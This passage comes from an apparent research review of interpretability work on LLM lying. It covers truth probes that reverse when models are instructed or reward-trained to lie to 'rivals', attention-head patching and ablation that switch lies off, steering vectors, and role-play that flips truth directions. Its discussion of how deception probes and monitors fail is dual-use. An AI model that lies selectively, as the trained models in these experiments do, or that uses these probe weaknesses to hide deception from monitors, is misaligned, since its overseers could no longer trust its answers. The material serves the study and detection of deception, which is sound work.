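The last two models never learned to lie selectively. They gave every rival the same value, which was false about half the time because the bit is random, and their ally-trained probes did not reverse. One explanation is that an ally-trained probe picks up a mixture of the truth and the answer the model is about to give. If the answer to rivals never varies, it can't affect how the probe ranks rival trials, so the ranking depends on the truth. On this account, the probe follows the answer the model actually gives, and reverses only when that answer is usually the opposite of the truth. Scoring one probe against both the prescribed and the actual answer on trials where the model makes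 mistakes would settle this, but Jayabahu did not report that comparison.

A model can also give the same answer every time while the strength of its preference for that answer varies. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from premises, and it replied "YES" to all 1,200. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964. But the gap between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" did nearly as well, at 0.887, and moving the threshold on this gap raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The two fixed-answer models might similarly have favoured their usual reply more or less strongly depending on the bit. If so, their probes could still have been reading the coming answer.

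### What the second probe shows

Reversing the ally-trained probe's output would also rank Gemma's rival trials almost perfectly. That ranking could depend entirely on the answer the model is about to give, since anyone who knows that a model always lies to rivals can infer the truth from its answer. The reversed probe would then fail on allies.

The probe trained on both kinds of trial can't rely on the answer in this way. The true bit equals the prescribed answer when the listener is an ally and its opposite when the listener is a rival, and no weighted sum of the answer and the listener's role can reproduce that rule. The final layer must therefore contain something else that tracks the bit. In the Mistral model, probes trained on both kinds of trial read the bit at 1.000 and the prescribed letter at 0.975 from the same final-layer activations.

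The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights is above 0.9 in the early layers of four reward-trained models, but only 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer. It would be −1 if the second probe were the first one reversed. We would expect a moderate positive cosine if the ally-trained probe combined the truth with the answer and the second probe captured only the truth.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second probe had 700 training trials and the ally-trained one had about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare them with equal numbers of trials, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Sample size probably doesn't explain much of it, since too little data normally pushes a probe's score towards 0.5, and 0.006 is far below that. The second probe also needs rival trials with known true answers, which is a more serious limitation in practice.

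A larger limitation is that the prompt contains the bit's value. The second probe reaches an AUC of 1.000 by layer 4, so it may be reading a value copied from the prompt and carried through to the last layer. The AUC shows that the bit is recoverable, but not that the model believes the bit has that value or uses what the probe reads when it chooses its answer. Adding the second probe's direction to the residual stream had almost no effect on the reward-trained Gemma model's answers.

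### When the model has to work out the bit

To test whether the probe was only finding a copied token, Jayabahu wrote prompts that never state the bit. In one example, queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is therefore 0, but swapping the numbers or changing "fewer" to "more" would make it 1.

In Gemma-2-9B, which in this experiment was only instructed to lie, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed near chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24 of 42. Other probes already identified the larger number and the direction of the rule perfectly at layers 8 and 16. This suggests that the model combined these two pieces of information somewhere between layers 16 and 24, though a linear probe could also be using a richer combination of features that the model never uses.

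The probe did not depend much on the wording either. Jayabahu trained it on two of the four kinds of prompt and tested it on the other two, where it scored 0.984 at layer 28 and 0.931 at the last layer.

The other results were weaker. In one set of trials, the model lied to only 54.5% of rivals and answered only 73.3% of allies correctly, and the score of the probe trained on allies never fell below 0.374. Qwen2.5-14B showed a clearer reversal, with that score falling to 0.285 at layer 40 of 48, while the probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 from layer 32. Reinforcement learning failed in three attempts to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit. So no model has shown a near-zero probe score while lying reliably about a truth it had to infer.

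One control shows how easily a probe can reverse for reasons unrelated to lying. Jayabahu trained a probe using only prompts with the "greater" version of the rule, so the bit always matched which number was larger. On prompts with the opposite rule, the probe's AUC for the bit was exactly 0 at layers 16 and 20. By layer 28, when the model had apparently computed the bit, the same kind of probe scored 0.939. At the earlier layers, the probe had learned which number was larger instead of the bit.

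### Correct answers and sincere answers

Aliasing affects probes for correctness too. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) sampled several answers to each question from four models, then asked each model whether its answers were right. A model usually endorses its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness could be tracking either the facts or the model's opinion. Lu therefore tested the probes on correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

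The probes were directions from the average activation on wrong answers to the average on correct ones. Lu fitted them on either maths or film questions and tested them on the other subject. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probe tended to rank wrong but endorsed answers above correct but unendorsed ones, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Correctness and endorsement are opposite labels in this subset, so the AUCs for correctness were 0.126 to 0.433.

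A probe that follows the model's opinion may detect lies better than one that follows the facts, because a liar contradicts what it believes. But Lu notes that the signal might instead reflect the model's commitment to an answer it has already written. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives some support to that reading, because in its dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed probe's output moved with the answer the model kept.

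Probes that learn to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones have a related problem. If a model always obeys, "the prompt asked for a lie" and "the model lied" are the same label. Jayabahu calculates how often the two agree when the prompts call for a lie equally often as for honesty:

agreement = ½[(1 − *h*) + *d*]

where *h* is the share of false answers under the honest instruction and *d* the share under the deceptive one, counting only rival trials. For an instructed Gemma-2-9B that obeyed perfectly, agreement was 1, so no test on those trials could separate the labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, with *h* at 0.118 and *d* at 0.688, it was 0.785, which leaves cases to test.

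Jayabahu ran such a test on Gemma with more varied instructions, measuring how well probes trained on the instruction ranked obedient lies above disobedient truths at the final layer. The AUC was 0.607 when one wording of the instruction was held out of training, and 0.080 when another was. Because a change of wording can reverse the ranking in this way, such a probe is not a dependable measure of whether the model lied.

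### Retraining the probe for each prompt

Researchers who compare several prompts can train a new probe for each one or apply a single frozen probe to all of them. Jayabahu compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals. In this experiment the model replied with the digit itself.

When each prompt had its own ally-trained probe, the final-layer AUCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. But a single probe trained on the ally trials of one reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 other prompts, so the low AUCs are not good evidence that some wordings reverse the model's representation of the truth.

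The scores differed most on the most forceful prompt, where the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both classified every held-out ally trial for that prompt correctly, so both would have passed the usual check on a probe. Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread. Retrained probes scored 0.998 and 0.080 on two prompts that produced lies on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials. Across 12 pairs of prompts with similar lying rates, the median gap in score was 0.335 for retrained probes. For the frozen probe it was 0.025, over the 10 pairs where both scores existed.

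The prompts did change the activations. CKA between the reference prompt and the others was at least 0.983 up to layer 8 but fell to between 0.568 and 0.969 by layer 28. From layer 16 onwards, all 14 prompts shifted the activations more on rival trials than on ally trials. A direction that reads the bit can evidently keep working despite a large change in the surrounding geometry.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found a similar sensitivity among 2,000 deception probes, and the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. According to Jayabahu, that study scored every probe on the same evaluation data, so the variation came from the probes.

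A frozen probe is the right way to test whether a direction learned in one condition still works in another. Its score can still depend on the reference prompt, and Jayabahu did not try other references. To find out whether a condition contains the information, one should train a new probe there, with labels that separate the truth from the answer. When Jayabahu applied a probe trained on both kinds of listener in the stated-bit game to the inferred-bit game, its AUC fell as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma model. New probes trained on the inferred-bit game reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the frozen probe's low score did not mean the information had been lost.

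Retraining a probe for each prompt on honest answers alone, then comparing scores on lies, doesn't show whether the probe reads the truth or the answer the model is about to give. The scores may differ because the activations changed, or only because training produced a different one of the many directions that fit the honest data.

### Reversed scores on a map of layers

In one training run of Gemma-2-9B, the ally-trained probe scored 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27 and 0 from layer 29 to the end. The probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 from layer 4 to layer 42, so the drop is better read as the point where the answer begins to outweigh the truth along the ally-trained probe's direction. A map based only on the ally-trained probe would instead mark layer 26 as where the truth disappears or reverses. The reversed probes that Campbell and colleagues found after layer 23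 of Llama-2-70b-chat may have the same explanation as this drop, because the truth and the coming answer also had the same label in their honest runs.

The reversal happens at different depths in different models. In the reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B that lied to every rival, the ally-trained probe was perfect at layers 10 to 13 and completely reversed at layers 18 to 21. In Qwen2.5-14B, it was still perfect at layer 24 and completely reversed at layer 40. The Llama-3.1-8B range overlaps with the layers where the truth directions of Llama-2-7b-chat turn, so it is more plausible that the two methods detect the same growing answer signal.

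Whether the reversal appears also depends on how reliably the model lies. Jayabahu followed Llama-3.1-8B through three training runs on the digit version of the game. The ally-trained probe at the final layer scored 1.000 until the model was lying to at least 90% of rivals, then fell to nearly 0. The bit stayed readable in the middle layers throughout. There is no fixed threshold, since the instructed Gemma model produced a score of 0.015 while lying to only 80% of rivals. Still, two models could give very different maps because one lies more consistently, even if both represent the truth equally clearly.

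A layer map should therefore plot two curves. The first comes from a probe trained on both honest and lying runs, always with the truth as its label, and shows the layers where the truth is readable. The second comes from a probe trained only on honest runs and tested on lies, and shows the layers where the answer the model is about to give influences the probe more than the truth does. The first curve is easy to produce for instructed lying, because the experimenter knows whether each statement is true. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying would have no confirmed lies to train on, and Jayabahu offers no way to identify a truth probe without them.

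## Which layers and attention heads change the answer?

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers also alter parts of a model while it runs and check whether the answer changes. In Llama-2-70b-chat, overwriting the outputs of 46 attention heads in layers 19 to 23 makes a lying model tell the truth most of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two studies with different methods found influential heads in layers 13 to 15.

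### One run donates, another receives

Campbell and colleagues ran Llama-2-70b-chat on a statement with an honest system prompt (the donor run) and saved the outputs of its attention heads. They then ran it on the same statement with a lying prompt (the recipient run), but replaced some of the heads' outputs with the saved ones, so everything the model computed afterward used the altered values. The patch succeeds if the model now answers truthfully.

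*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses a finer measure. It calculates how far a patch restores the gap between the output scores of the two possible answers. A common way to express this is

recovery = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

where each term is the score gap, or simply the accuracy, in that run. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that the recipient now behaves like the donor.

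A patch can raise a lying model's accuracy on true-or-false questions without making the model honest. If the patch destroyed the model's information about the truth, the model would guess, and its accuracy would rise from 2% to about 50%. Only a score well above 50% shows that the patch restored honest answers.

Patching the whole residual stream at the last token of the last layer always changes the answer, because that vector determines it. Patching a head's output changes only what that head adds to the stream, so a changed answer is more informative in that case.

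A successful patch shows that a set of heads is sufficient to change the answer, but not that it is necessary for lying. Patching in outputs from an honest run removes whatever the heads contributed to the lie, but it also adds an honest signal, which might override the lie even if the removal alone would not have stopped it. The usual test of necessity is ablation, which replaces the heads' outputs with zeros or with an average that favours neither answer. Neither patching nor ablation shows where the difference between honesty and lying first arises, since a head at layer 13 may only pass on a difference that already existed at layer 9.

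### Forty-six heads in Llama-2-70b-chat

Campbell and colleagues first patched every head in five neighbouring layers at a time, over the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Patching fewer layers at once had smaller effects, with layer 19 standing out. On its own, 63% is weak evidence of restored honesty, because damage alone could raise accuracy almost as high.

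To find the heads responsible, Campbell and colleagues then patched all but one of the 320 heads in the five layers, leaving out each in turn, on 50 statements about scientific facts. Leaving out a head lowered accuracy for only 46 of them, or 0.9% of the heads in the model. Patching just these 46 gave 83% accuracy on the full set of scientific facts. The researchers suggest that some of the other heads counteract the change, or that patching many heads adds noise.

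The search used only 50 statements, so one changed answer moved accuracy by two percentage points, and a single borderline statement could make a head qualify. Leaving out one head at a time also misses heads that can compensate for each other.

A separate experiment supports the choice of layers. Campbell and colleagues used concept erasure, which alters activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from telling true statements from false ones. They applied it to the last 15 tokens, five layers at a time. In most ranges of layers, the erasure made little difference to the model's answers. It had the largest effects in layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29, so the model probably uses information about truth there.

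They had chosen the 46 heads with one topic and one pair of prompts, and then tested the same heads on other topics and prompts. The results varied widely:

| Lying prompt | Topic | Lying | Lying, patched | Honest | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph-long prompt (used to choose the heads) | Scientific facts | 4.4% | 83.0% | 96.2% | 86% |
| Same | Chemical elements | 15.1% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 62% |
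| Same | Inventions | 19.7% | 40.2% | 81.1% | 33% |
| "in a lying manner" | Scientific facts | 2.5% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99% |
| "in a lying manner" | Inventions | 7.9% | 89.0% | 93.7% | 95% |
| "in an inaccurate manner" | Scientific facts | 2.5% | 44.0% | 96.2% | 44% |
| "in an inaccurate manner" | Companies | 3.1% | 29.5% | 98.4% | 28% |

The 98.1% is the most convincing result here, because it comes from a prompt that wasn't used to choose the heads and can't result from damage to the model. The score for chemical elements is better than it looks, since the honest model got only 65% right. But the patch mostly failed on inventions under the original prompt, and it mostly failed when the instruction asked for inaccurate answers. Under that "inaccurate" prompt, changing the pre-filled opening of the reply raised the patched score for scientific facts from 44% to 74%.

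A few of the high scores mean little. One prompt told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, but the model mostly failed to follow it and still got 81% of the scientific facts right, which left few lies for patching to correct. Patching raised the score to 92%.

Campbell and colleagues also patched the outputs of the 46 heads from lying runs into honest ones. With the paragraph-long prompt, this lowered accuracy on scientific facts from 96% to 20%, so the heads could produce lies as well as prevent them. With the prompt "in a deceptive manner", patching in honest outputs raised the lying model's accuracy from 8% to 89%, but patching in lying outputs lowered the honest model's accuracy only from 96% to 71%. Under that wording, patching the 46 heads was enough to stop most lies but usually didn't make the honest model lie, so other parts of the model must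 contribute to lying.

### The tokens before the answer

Patching the last token alone had almost no effect. On scientific facts with the paragraph-long prompt, the lying model's accuracy depended on how many tokens Campbell and colleagues patched:

| Tokens patched, counting back from the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| 1 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 35.2% |
| 10 | 35.2% |
| 15 | 70.4% |
| 20 | 81.1% |
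| 25 | 83.0% |

The probes in the same study read the last token, where many heads' codes for truth had reversed after layer 23. But overwriting the 46 heads' outputs at that token barely changes the answer. The lie depends much more on what these heads write at earlier tokens, where later layers can read it. The reversal at the last token is therefore more useful for detecting a consequence of the lie than for choosing where to intervene.

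Accuracy doubled when the patch grew from 10 tokens to 15. By a rough count, the added tokens include part of the marker that closes the user's turn, which sits between the statement and the pre-filled reply.

*Can LLMs Lie?* points to the same kind of token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study used open questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?", sometimes with an instruction to lie. Between the question and the reply, the chat format inserts a few tokens with no content, which the study calls dummy tokens. The researchers used the logit lens to see which word each layer's output pointed to. At the question mark, the late layers pointed to the correct answer, "Canberra". At a dummy token shortly afterwards, their predictions shifted between wrong answers such as "Sydney" and "Perth", and the model then replied "Melbourne".

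To test whether the dummy tokens mattered, the researchers set the outputs of parts of the model to zero and had another language model grade the quality of the resulting lies, averaging over 200 examples. Zeroing the feed-forward networks at the dummy tokens in layers between about 1 and 15 weakened the lies, and the model often told the truth instead. The researchers also blocked particular attention links. This impaired lying most when it cut the dummy tokens off from the subject of the question (here "Australia") at around layer 10, or from words such as "lie" at around layers 11 to 12. The result seemed to reach the last token at around layer 13.

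This is the most detailed account so far of how a model produces an instructed lie. It also avoids the problem of lucky guesses on true-or-false questions, because a damaged model is unlikely to reply "Canberra" by chance. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers found a similar sequence in later layers, about 13 to 23 of 28.

The researchers tested every head in layers 13 and 15, and only a few had much effect on their own. They then searched all 1,024 heads for a set to zero, starting with the head whose removal reduced lying most and repeatedly adding the one that helped most in combination with those already chosen. With 12 heads zeroed, the model told to lie gave false answers no more often than it did without that instruction.

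The study concludes that the model uses the dummy tokens specifically for lying, because zeroing the same parts had little effect when the model was answering truthfully. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the model answers truthfully by default and depends on the instruction only when it lies. Zeroing the heads that carry the word "lie" forward would therefore return it to truthful answers. The 12 heads could be essential to following this instruction without having anything to do with deception as such.

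### The same heads shift the answer and the geometry

Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads that cause lying also cause the rotation of the truth direction. They averaged each head's output over lying runs and put this average into honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each. Most heads had little or no effect when patched one at a time. The heads with the largest effects were concentrated in layers 13 to 15, but honest and lying runs begin to separate at around layer 9, so these heads probably act on a difference that already exists.

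Next, they ranked the heads by effect and patched the top one, the top two, and so on up to 30. For each set, they measured how much patching changed the gap between the output scores for the correct and incorrect answers, and how much of the rotation appeared in the patched honest runs. The two measures rose together, and a handful of heads produced most of the effect on the answer. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either measure.

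Yang and colleagues are right to conclude only that the rotation and the lying behaviour have some common cause. The last layer must encode the answer, so any patch that changes the model's answers will also change the truth direction there. Their rotation score includes the last layer, so it would have risen along with the behaviour even if the rotation did not help produce the lie. The finding that patching so few heads is enough to change the answers is more informative.

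### Why redundant heads look unnecessary

If either of two heads can produce a lie on its own, removing just one won't change the answer. Patching may then show that a head is sufficient while ablation shows that it isn't necessary, and both results will be correct.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* found this pattern in sycophancy, a related behaviour. In each of 12 models, it identified the heads whose activity differed most between true and false statements, and also between users with right and wrong opinions. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages had a clear effect on sycophancy in Mistral-7B but not in models with 70 billion parameters, although patching the same heads still changed sycophancy in the larger models. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since larger models have more heads that do the same job.

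Llama-2-70b-chat, the model Campbell and colleagues studied, is about as large. They patched 46 of its attention heads but did not ablate them. Their results show that these heads can change the answer, but the model may be able to lie without them.

The heads that *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* identified also matter for instructed lying. Path patching replaces what one component passes to another and leaves the component's other effects alone. In these tests, connections from the identified heads restored more of the original answer than connections from other heads did, by a factor that ranged from 3.6 in Llama-3.1-70B to 540 in Phi-4 (14 billion parameters). Such large ratios arise mostly because the other heads' connections had an effect close to zero, so the difference between 3.6 and 540 is weak evidence of how much the heads matter in each model.

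### What does a successful patch carry?

An honest run and a lying run on the same statement differ in the instruction and in the answer the model is about to give. A patch from the honest run into the lying run could work by transferring the instruction to be honest, which later layers would use to compute the answer, or by transferring the finished answer. Transferring information about whether the statement is true would change nothing, because that information is the same in both runs.

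Using a different statement in the donor run would separate these possibilities. Suppose that the recipient is lying about "Tokyo is in Japan" and would normally answer "False". The table gives its answer after a successful patch from an honest run:

| What the patch carries | Donor statement: "Tokyo is in Japan" | Donor statement: "Tokyo is in Poland" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction | "True" | "True" |
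| Only the truth of the donor's statement | "False" | "True" |
| Only the donor's answer | "True" | "False" |

Campbell and colleagues patched between runs on the same statement, so their experiment corresponds to the middle column, where the instruction and the answer give the same result. The weak effect at the last token counts against the simplest version of the second explanation, in which the 46 heads write the finished answer there, just before the model replies. The heads could still write the answer earlier, as the wrong city names at the dummy tokens suggest.

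The averaged patch that Yang and colleagues used is more informative. If an average covers true and false statements equally, it favours neither "True" nor "False" and contains no information about any particular statement, so it can carry only the instruction from the lying runs. Yet inserting it moved the model away from the correct answer, whether that was "True" or "False". Inserting the same vector for every statement can't by itself reverse a truth direction, so later layers must combine it with the model's information about the statement. This fits the finding in *Can LLMs Lie?* that attention to the word "lie" matters at layers 11 to 12, just before these heads.

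Jayabahu copied the whole residual stream from a run with an ally into a run with a rival, about midway through the model. In models that lied to every rival and told every ally the truth, this changed at least 95% of the answers. Jayabahu points out that this patch replaces everything the stream encodes at once, including the listener's role, the truth and the upcoming answer, so it can't show which of them matters.

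The same experiment shows why researchers need to check how often the recipient model lies without the patch. In Llama-3.1-8B, the patch changed 99 to 100% of answers after reward training but only about 50 to 61% when the model was instructed to lie. This gap may not reflect a difference between trained and instructed deception, because the instructed model lied to only 73.5% of rivals, and a patch that turned every lie into the truth could not have changed more answers than that. The gap disappeared in other models where both versions lied equally reliably.

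Other controls test whether the particular heads matter. Random heads are the most common comparison, but 30 heads drawn at random from the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct will include only about three from layers 13 to 15. A null result for random heads may therefore show only that those layers are important. Drawing the random heads from the same layers would be a stricter test. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* also matched random heads by the size of their output weights, which rules out that any heads with large outputs would have the same effect.

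Another safeguard is to choose the heads in one setting and test them in another. Merrill and Srivastava (2026) did this in *The Point of No Return*, using scenarios where models had an incentive to deceive but were not told to. In each of four models, a set of fewer than 10% of the heads, chosen in one scenario, also reduced deception in the others. This makes it less likely that the heads respond only to the wording of one prompt, although they might still carry a decision that has already been made.

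### The better truth probe has less control

A direction that tracks the truth accurately may be a poor way to change what the model says. To steer an instructed Gemma-2-9B, Jayabahu added one of two directions to the residual stream at layer 32 of 42, in varying positive and negative amounts, and counted truthful answers to rivals. One direction came from the ally-trained probe and the other from the more accurate probe trained on both allies and rivals.

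When the true bit was 1, the model told rivals the truth 42% of the time without steering. Steering with the direction from the better probe moved this figure only between 37% and 52%, while the ally-trained direction moved it between 16% and 93%. In a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B, Jayabahu made every such answer truthful by steering with the ally-trained direction, but the other direction had no effect at the same strength.

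Neither steering direction made the model honest. When the true bit was 0, the instructed Gemma model kept lying at nearly every dose. Jayabahu added the same amount on every trial, so the steering may have pushed the model towards answering "1", which is truthful only when the bit is 1. Results from models that had to infer the bit fit this reading. In Qwen2.5-14B, the ally-trained direction raised truthful answers from 53% to 69% when the bit was 1 but lowered them from 19% to 11% when it was 0. The letter code changed on every trial, so a preference for a particular letter would not explain this.

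If the ally-trained probe detects a mixture of the truth and the coming answer, the answer part would have more influence on what the model says. Training on rivals as well would remove much of that part, making the probe better at detecting the truth but less effective for steering the model. Jayabahu does not claim to have shown this, because steering along a truth feature that the model uses could also favour one answer over the other.

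The difference between the two directions depends on the layer. At layers 8 and 16 they were nearly identical and had similar effects. At layers 24 and 32 they differed more, and the ally-trained one was stronger. At layer 40 they differed even more, but neither had much effect, perhaps because only two layers remained to act on the change.

Jayabahu also tried to remove the truth direction from the reward-trained Gemma model, but a newly trained probe could still read the bit perfectly from the altered activations. Removing up to eight directions left the bit partly readable. The model's behaviour didn't change when the truth direction was removed, but because the information was still there, this isn't evidence that the model ignores it.

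Steering has worked better with directions that separate instructions to lie from instructions to tell the truth than with directions that separate true statements from false ones. *Can LLMs Lie?* compared prompts that asked for a lie with prompts that asked for the truth, and took the main direction of difference at each of layers 10 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a steering vector. Adding these vectors in the honest direction raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% when the prompt asked for lies, and adding them in the opposite direction lowered it to zero. The same vectors served for every question, so the information about which answer was correct had to come from the model.

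## Would any change of instruction or any reversed answer produce the same split?

A lying run differs from an honest run in both its instruction and the model's answer, and either difference could split the activations without any deception. Telling the model to talk like a grumpy old man also changes the instruction, and asking what someone sees from the other side of a table also reverses the answer. If runs like these diverge from ordinary runs at the same layers and in the same way, the split between honest and lying runs isn't specific to lying.

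### What ordinary system prompts do

Usama and Chang measured how much system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's message, change the activations of 17 chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They combined 20 prompts with the same 100 queries. At each layer, they calculated the CKA between the activations with a prompt and those without one, and counted the layer as altered if the average score was below 0.95. Their baseline score of 0.997 for identical prompts has a standard deviation of 0.003, so the threshold is about 16 standard deviations below it. (The paper puts this at about 300, which doesn't match its own figures.)

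| Category | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety." | 7.3% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points." | 44.5% |
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |

These averages cover the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The gap between persona and safety prompts was also large in Llama-3.1-70B (81.5% against 9.1%) and Qwen-2.5-72B (33.0% against 5.1%). Prompt length doesn't explain the gap, since the persona prompts were slightly shorter on average.

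The percentages may be too low. Usama and Chang calculate CKA over the tokens of one query at a time and then average over queries. Unless the queries are long, each calculation uses few points in thousands of dimensions, which makes ordinary CKA too high. CKA may therefore have stayed above 0.95 despite some real changes, although this probably affected all five categories.

None of the 20 prompts is an instruction to lie. But "You are a liar" would be a persona prompt, and so is the paragraph about a deceitful AI that Campbell and colleagues used. Persona prompts altered 78% of layers in Nemotron-Nano-8B, which belongs to the same Llama 3.1 family as the 8-billion-parameter model in the lying studies. An early split between honest and lying runs may therefore show only that the prompt gave the model a character to play.

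It is hard to predict how many layers a liar prompt would alter. The domain prompts also assign identities, such as lawyer or chef, but they altered only about half as many layers as the persona prompts. Among the personas, the share of layers altered ranged from 36% for a kindergarten teacher to 61% for a Shakespearean actor who speaks in iambic pentameter. Usama and Chang suggest that this share depends on how far the requested style is from the model's usual one. A liar who replies only "True" or "False" needs no new style, so a liar prompt might resemble the minimal prompts more than the Shakespearean one.

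An instruction can have a small effect on CKA and still be easy to detect. Usama and Chang trained a classifier at each layer to identify the prompt's category. In the 14 smaller models, the classifiers averaged 97.8% accuracy and reached at least 85% at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing. They conclude that the models encode every kind of prompt at every layer but restructure their computation at only a few.

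A simpler explanation is that the classifier used information that CKA removes. Its input was the difference between the activations with and without the prompt. If a prompt added the same vector to every token's activation, the classifier could easily identify it from this difference, but CKA would stay at 1 because it subtracts the average. The classifier may also have learned to recognize the individual prompts, since there were only 19 in this test.

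A probe that distinguishes an honest instruction from a deceptive one might succeed from the first few layers, long before honest and deceptive runs form visible clusters. Probes can also separate the two instructions when there is no lie to detect, as they did when Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value and so could not be lies.

Prompts also have their sharpest effect at different depths in different models. Usama and Chang found the steepest drop in CKA within the first 6% of the layers in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, but within the last 6% in Gemma-2, OLMo-2 and Phi-3.5. Someone who used the steepest drop to locate where deception begins might therefore only be measuring where that model responds to prompts in general.

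Opposite instructions can produce nearly the same curve. The prompt "You have no restrictions" and the safety prompts gave layer-by-layer CKA scores with an average correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang infer that both use the same computational pathways. But CKA measures only how much the arrangement of activations has changed, and two prompts can change it by the same amount in different ways.

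The instruction is therefore a serious confound for the first event in the layer map, the separation of honest and lying runs. It explains the rotation of the truth direction much less well, because a constant shift can't rotate a direction, and the lying prompt barely rotated it in Qwen-1.8b-chat, which never lied.

### Left and right across a table

Yang and colleagues tested whether the rotation requires falsehood by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a spatial puzzle. Alice and Bob sit facing each other, and a plant stands on Alice's left. The control question asks which side the plant is on from Alice's point of view, and the model can copy the true answer from the prompt. The other question asks about Bob's point of view, so the model must say the opposite to answer truthfully.

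Yang and colleagues computed the direction that separates "left" from "right" in each condition, instead of a truth direction. The two directions started out similar and diverged in later layers, as truth directions do when the model lies. The average rotation score over 20 prompts was 1.402, compared with 1.447 for lying, and a permutation test with 10,000 random shuffles of the labels gave p < 0.0001.

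This is good evidence that rotation isn't specific to deception. A monitor that flagged every rotated direction would also flag Bob's view of the plant. The misleading examples that Halawi and colleagues used also support this conclusion, since they involved no request to lie.

Yang and colleagues suggest that rotation may be a general mechanism for transforming what a model represents, which lying and perspective-taking both use. The similar scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because in both tasks the answer either repeats a fact or reverses it, depending on the condition. Any model that solves either task will get a high rotation score, because the directions start from the same words and end at opposite answers.

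The growing answer signal described earlier would be enough to produce the same split. For the spatial score, the answer part would need to be about 1.5 times as long as the part that encodes the stated side, compared with 1.6 for lying.

Shared components would be more convincing evidence of a common mechanism than shared geometry. Yang and colleagues patched attention heads only in the lying task, so it is unknown whether the influential heads in layers 13 to 15 also reverse left and right for Bob. If they do, lying probably uses a general reversal. If other heads reverse left and right, the two tasks may have little in common beyond their logical form.

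A general reversal would still need a trigger, so the heads that detect a request to lie could be specific to lying even if later heads serve many tasks. One of the model's sample replies to the puzzle begins with "Right", which is correct, but then places the plant on Bob's left before explaining that Alice's left is his right. The model may have a rule that a question about the person opposite calls for the opposite word. If so, the puzzle is a close match for instructed lying but a poor test of whether the model can imagine Bob's view.

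### Opposite day and a chatbot that became a god

Truth directions can also reverse over a conversation, as Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and filled in the reply themselves, once with "Yes" and once with "No". They trained a probe on the activations at the reply to tell factually correct replies from incorrect ones.

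In most experiments on lying, the activation might merely encode which word is about to appear. That can't be the case here because the answer is already in the text, but the activation could still encode whether the reply matched the model's prediction.

In the first test, a user declared it was opposite day, and two false answers followed as examples. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the probe began to score the false replies above the true ones. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected their probe had learned which reply was appropriate, not which was true, so they trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions and labelled every reply by whether it was actually true.

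The new probe also reversed in conversations that did not involve giving opposite answers. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two scripts as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end of each script, the probe scored false replies to questions about that topic above true ones. Gemma's accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero. On general factual questions, its accuracy was still 95% and the probe still ranked the replies correctly.

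The reversal in Gemma was already present at around layers 24 to 26, the first layers where a probe could reliably tell true replies from false ones, and it lasted through the later layers. If Gemma had worked out the ordinary answer at this position and then reversed it, the probe should still have ranked the replies correctly at some layers. In the Llama models, by contrast, the truth directions under an instruction to lie start out parallel and turn later.

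This suggests that Gemma was answering in character from the start. However, the recording is from the word "Yes", after the model has already processed the question. Gemma could have found the true answer and reversed it at earlier tokens, with attention heads then carrying only the result forward. Recording at the end of the question would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Several results suggest that the role matters more than the topic. In a script where two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious, the probe's ranking switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories about similar topics had much less effect. When the user ended the chakras conversation by asking for a review of its problems, and the model criticized its own replies, the probe's scores moved partway back. Lampinen and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to role-play, not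 to a lasting change in what the model believes.

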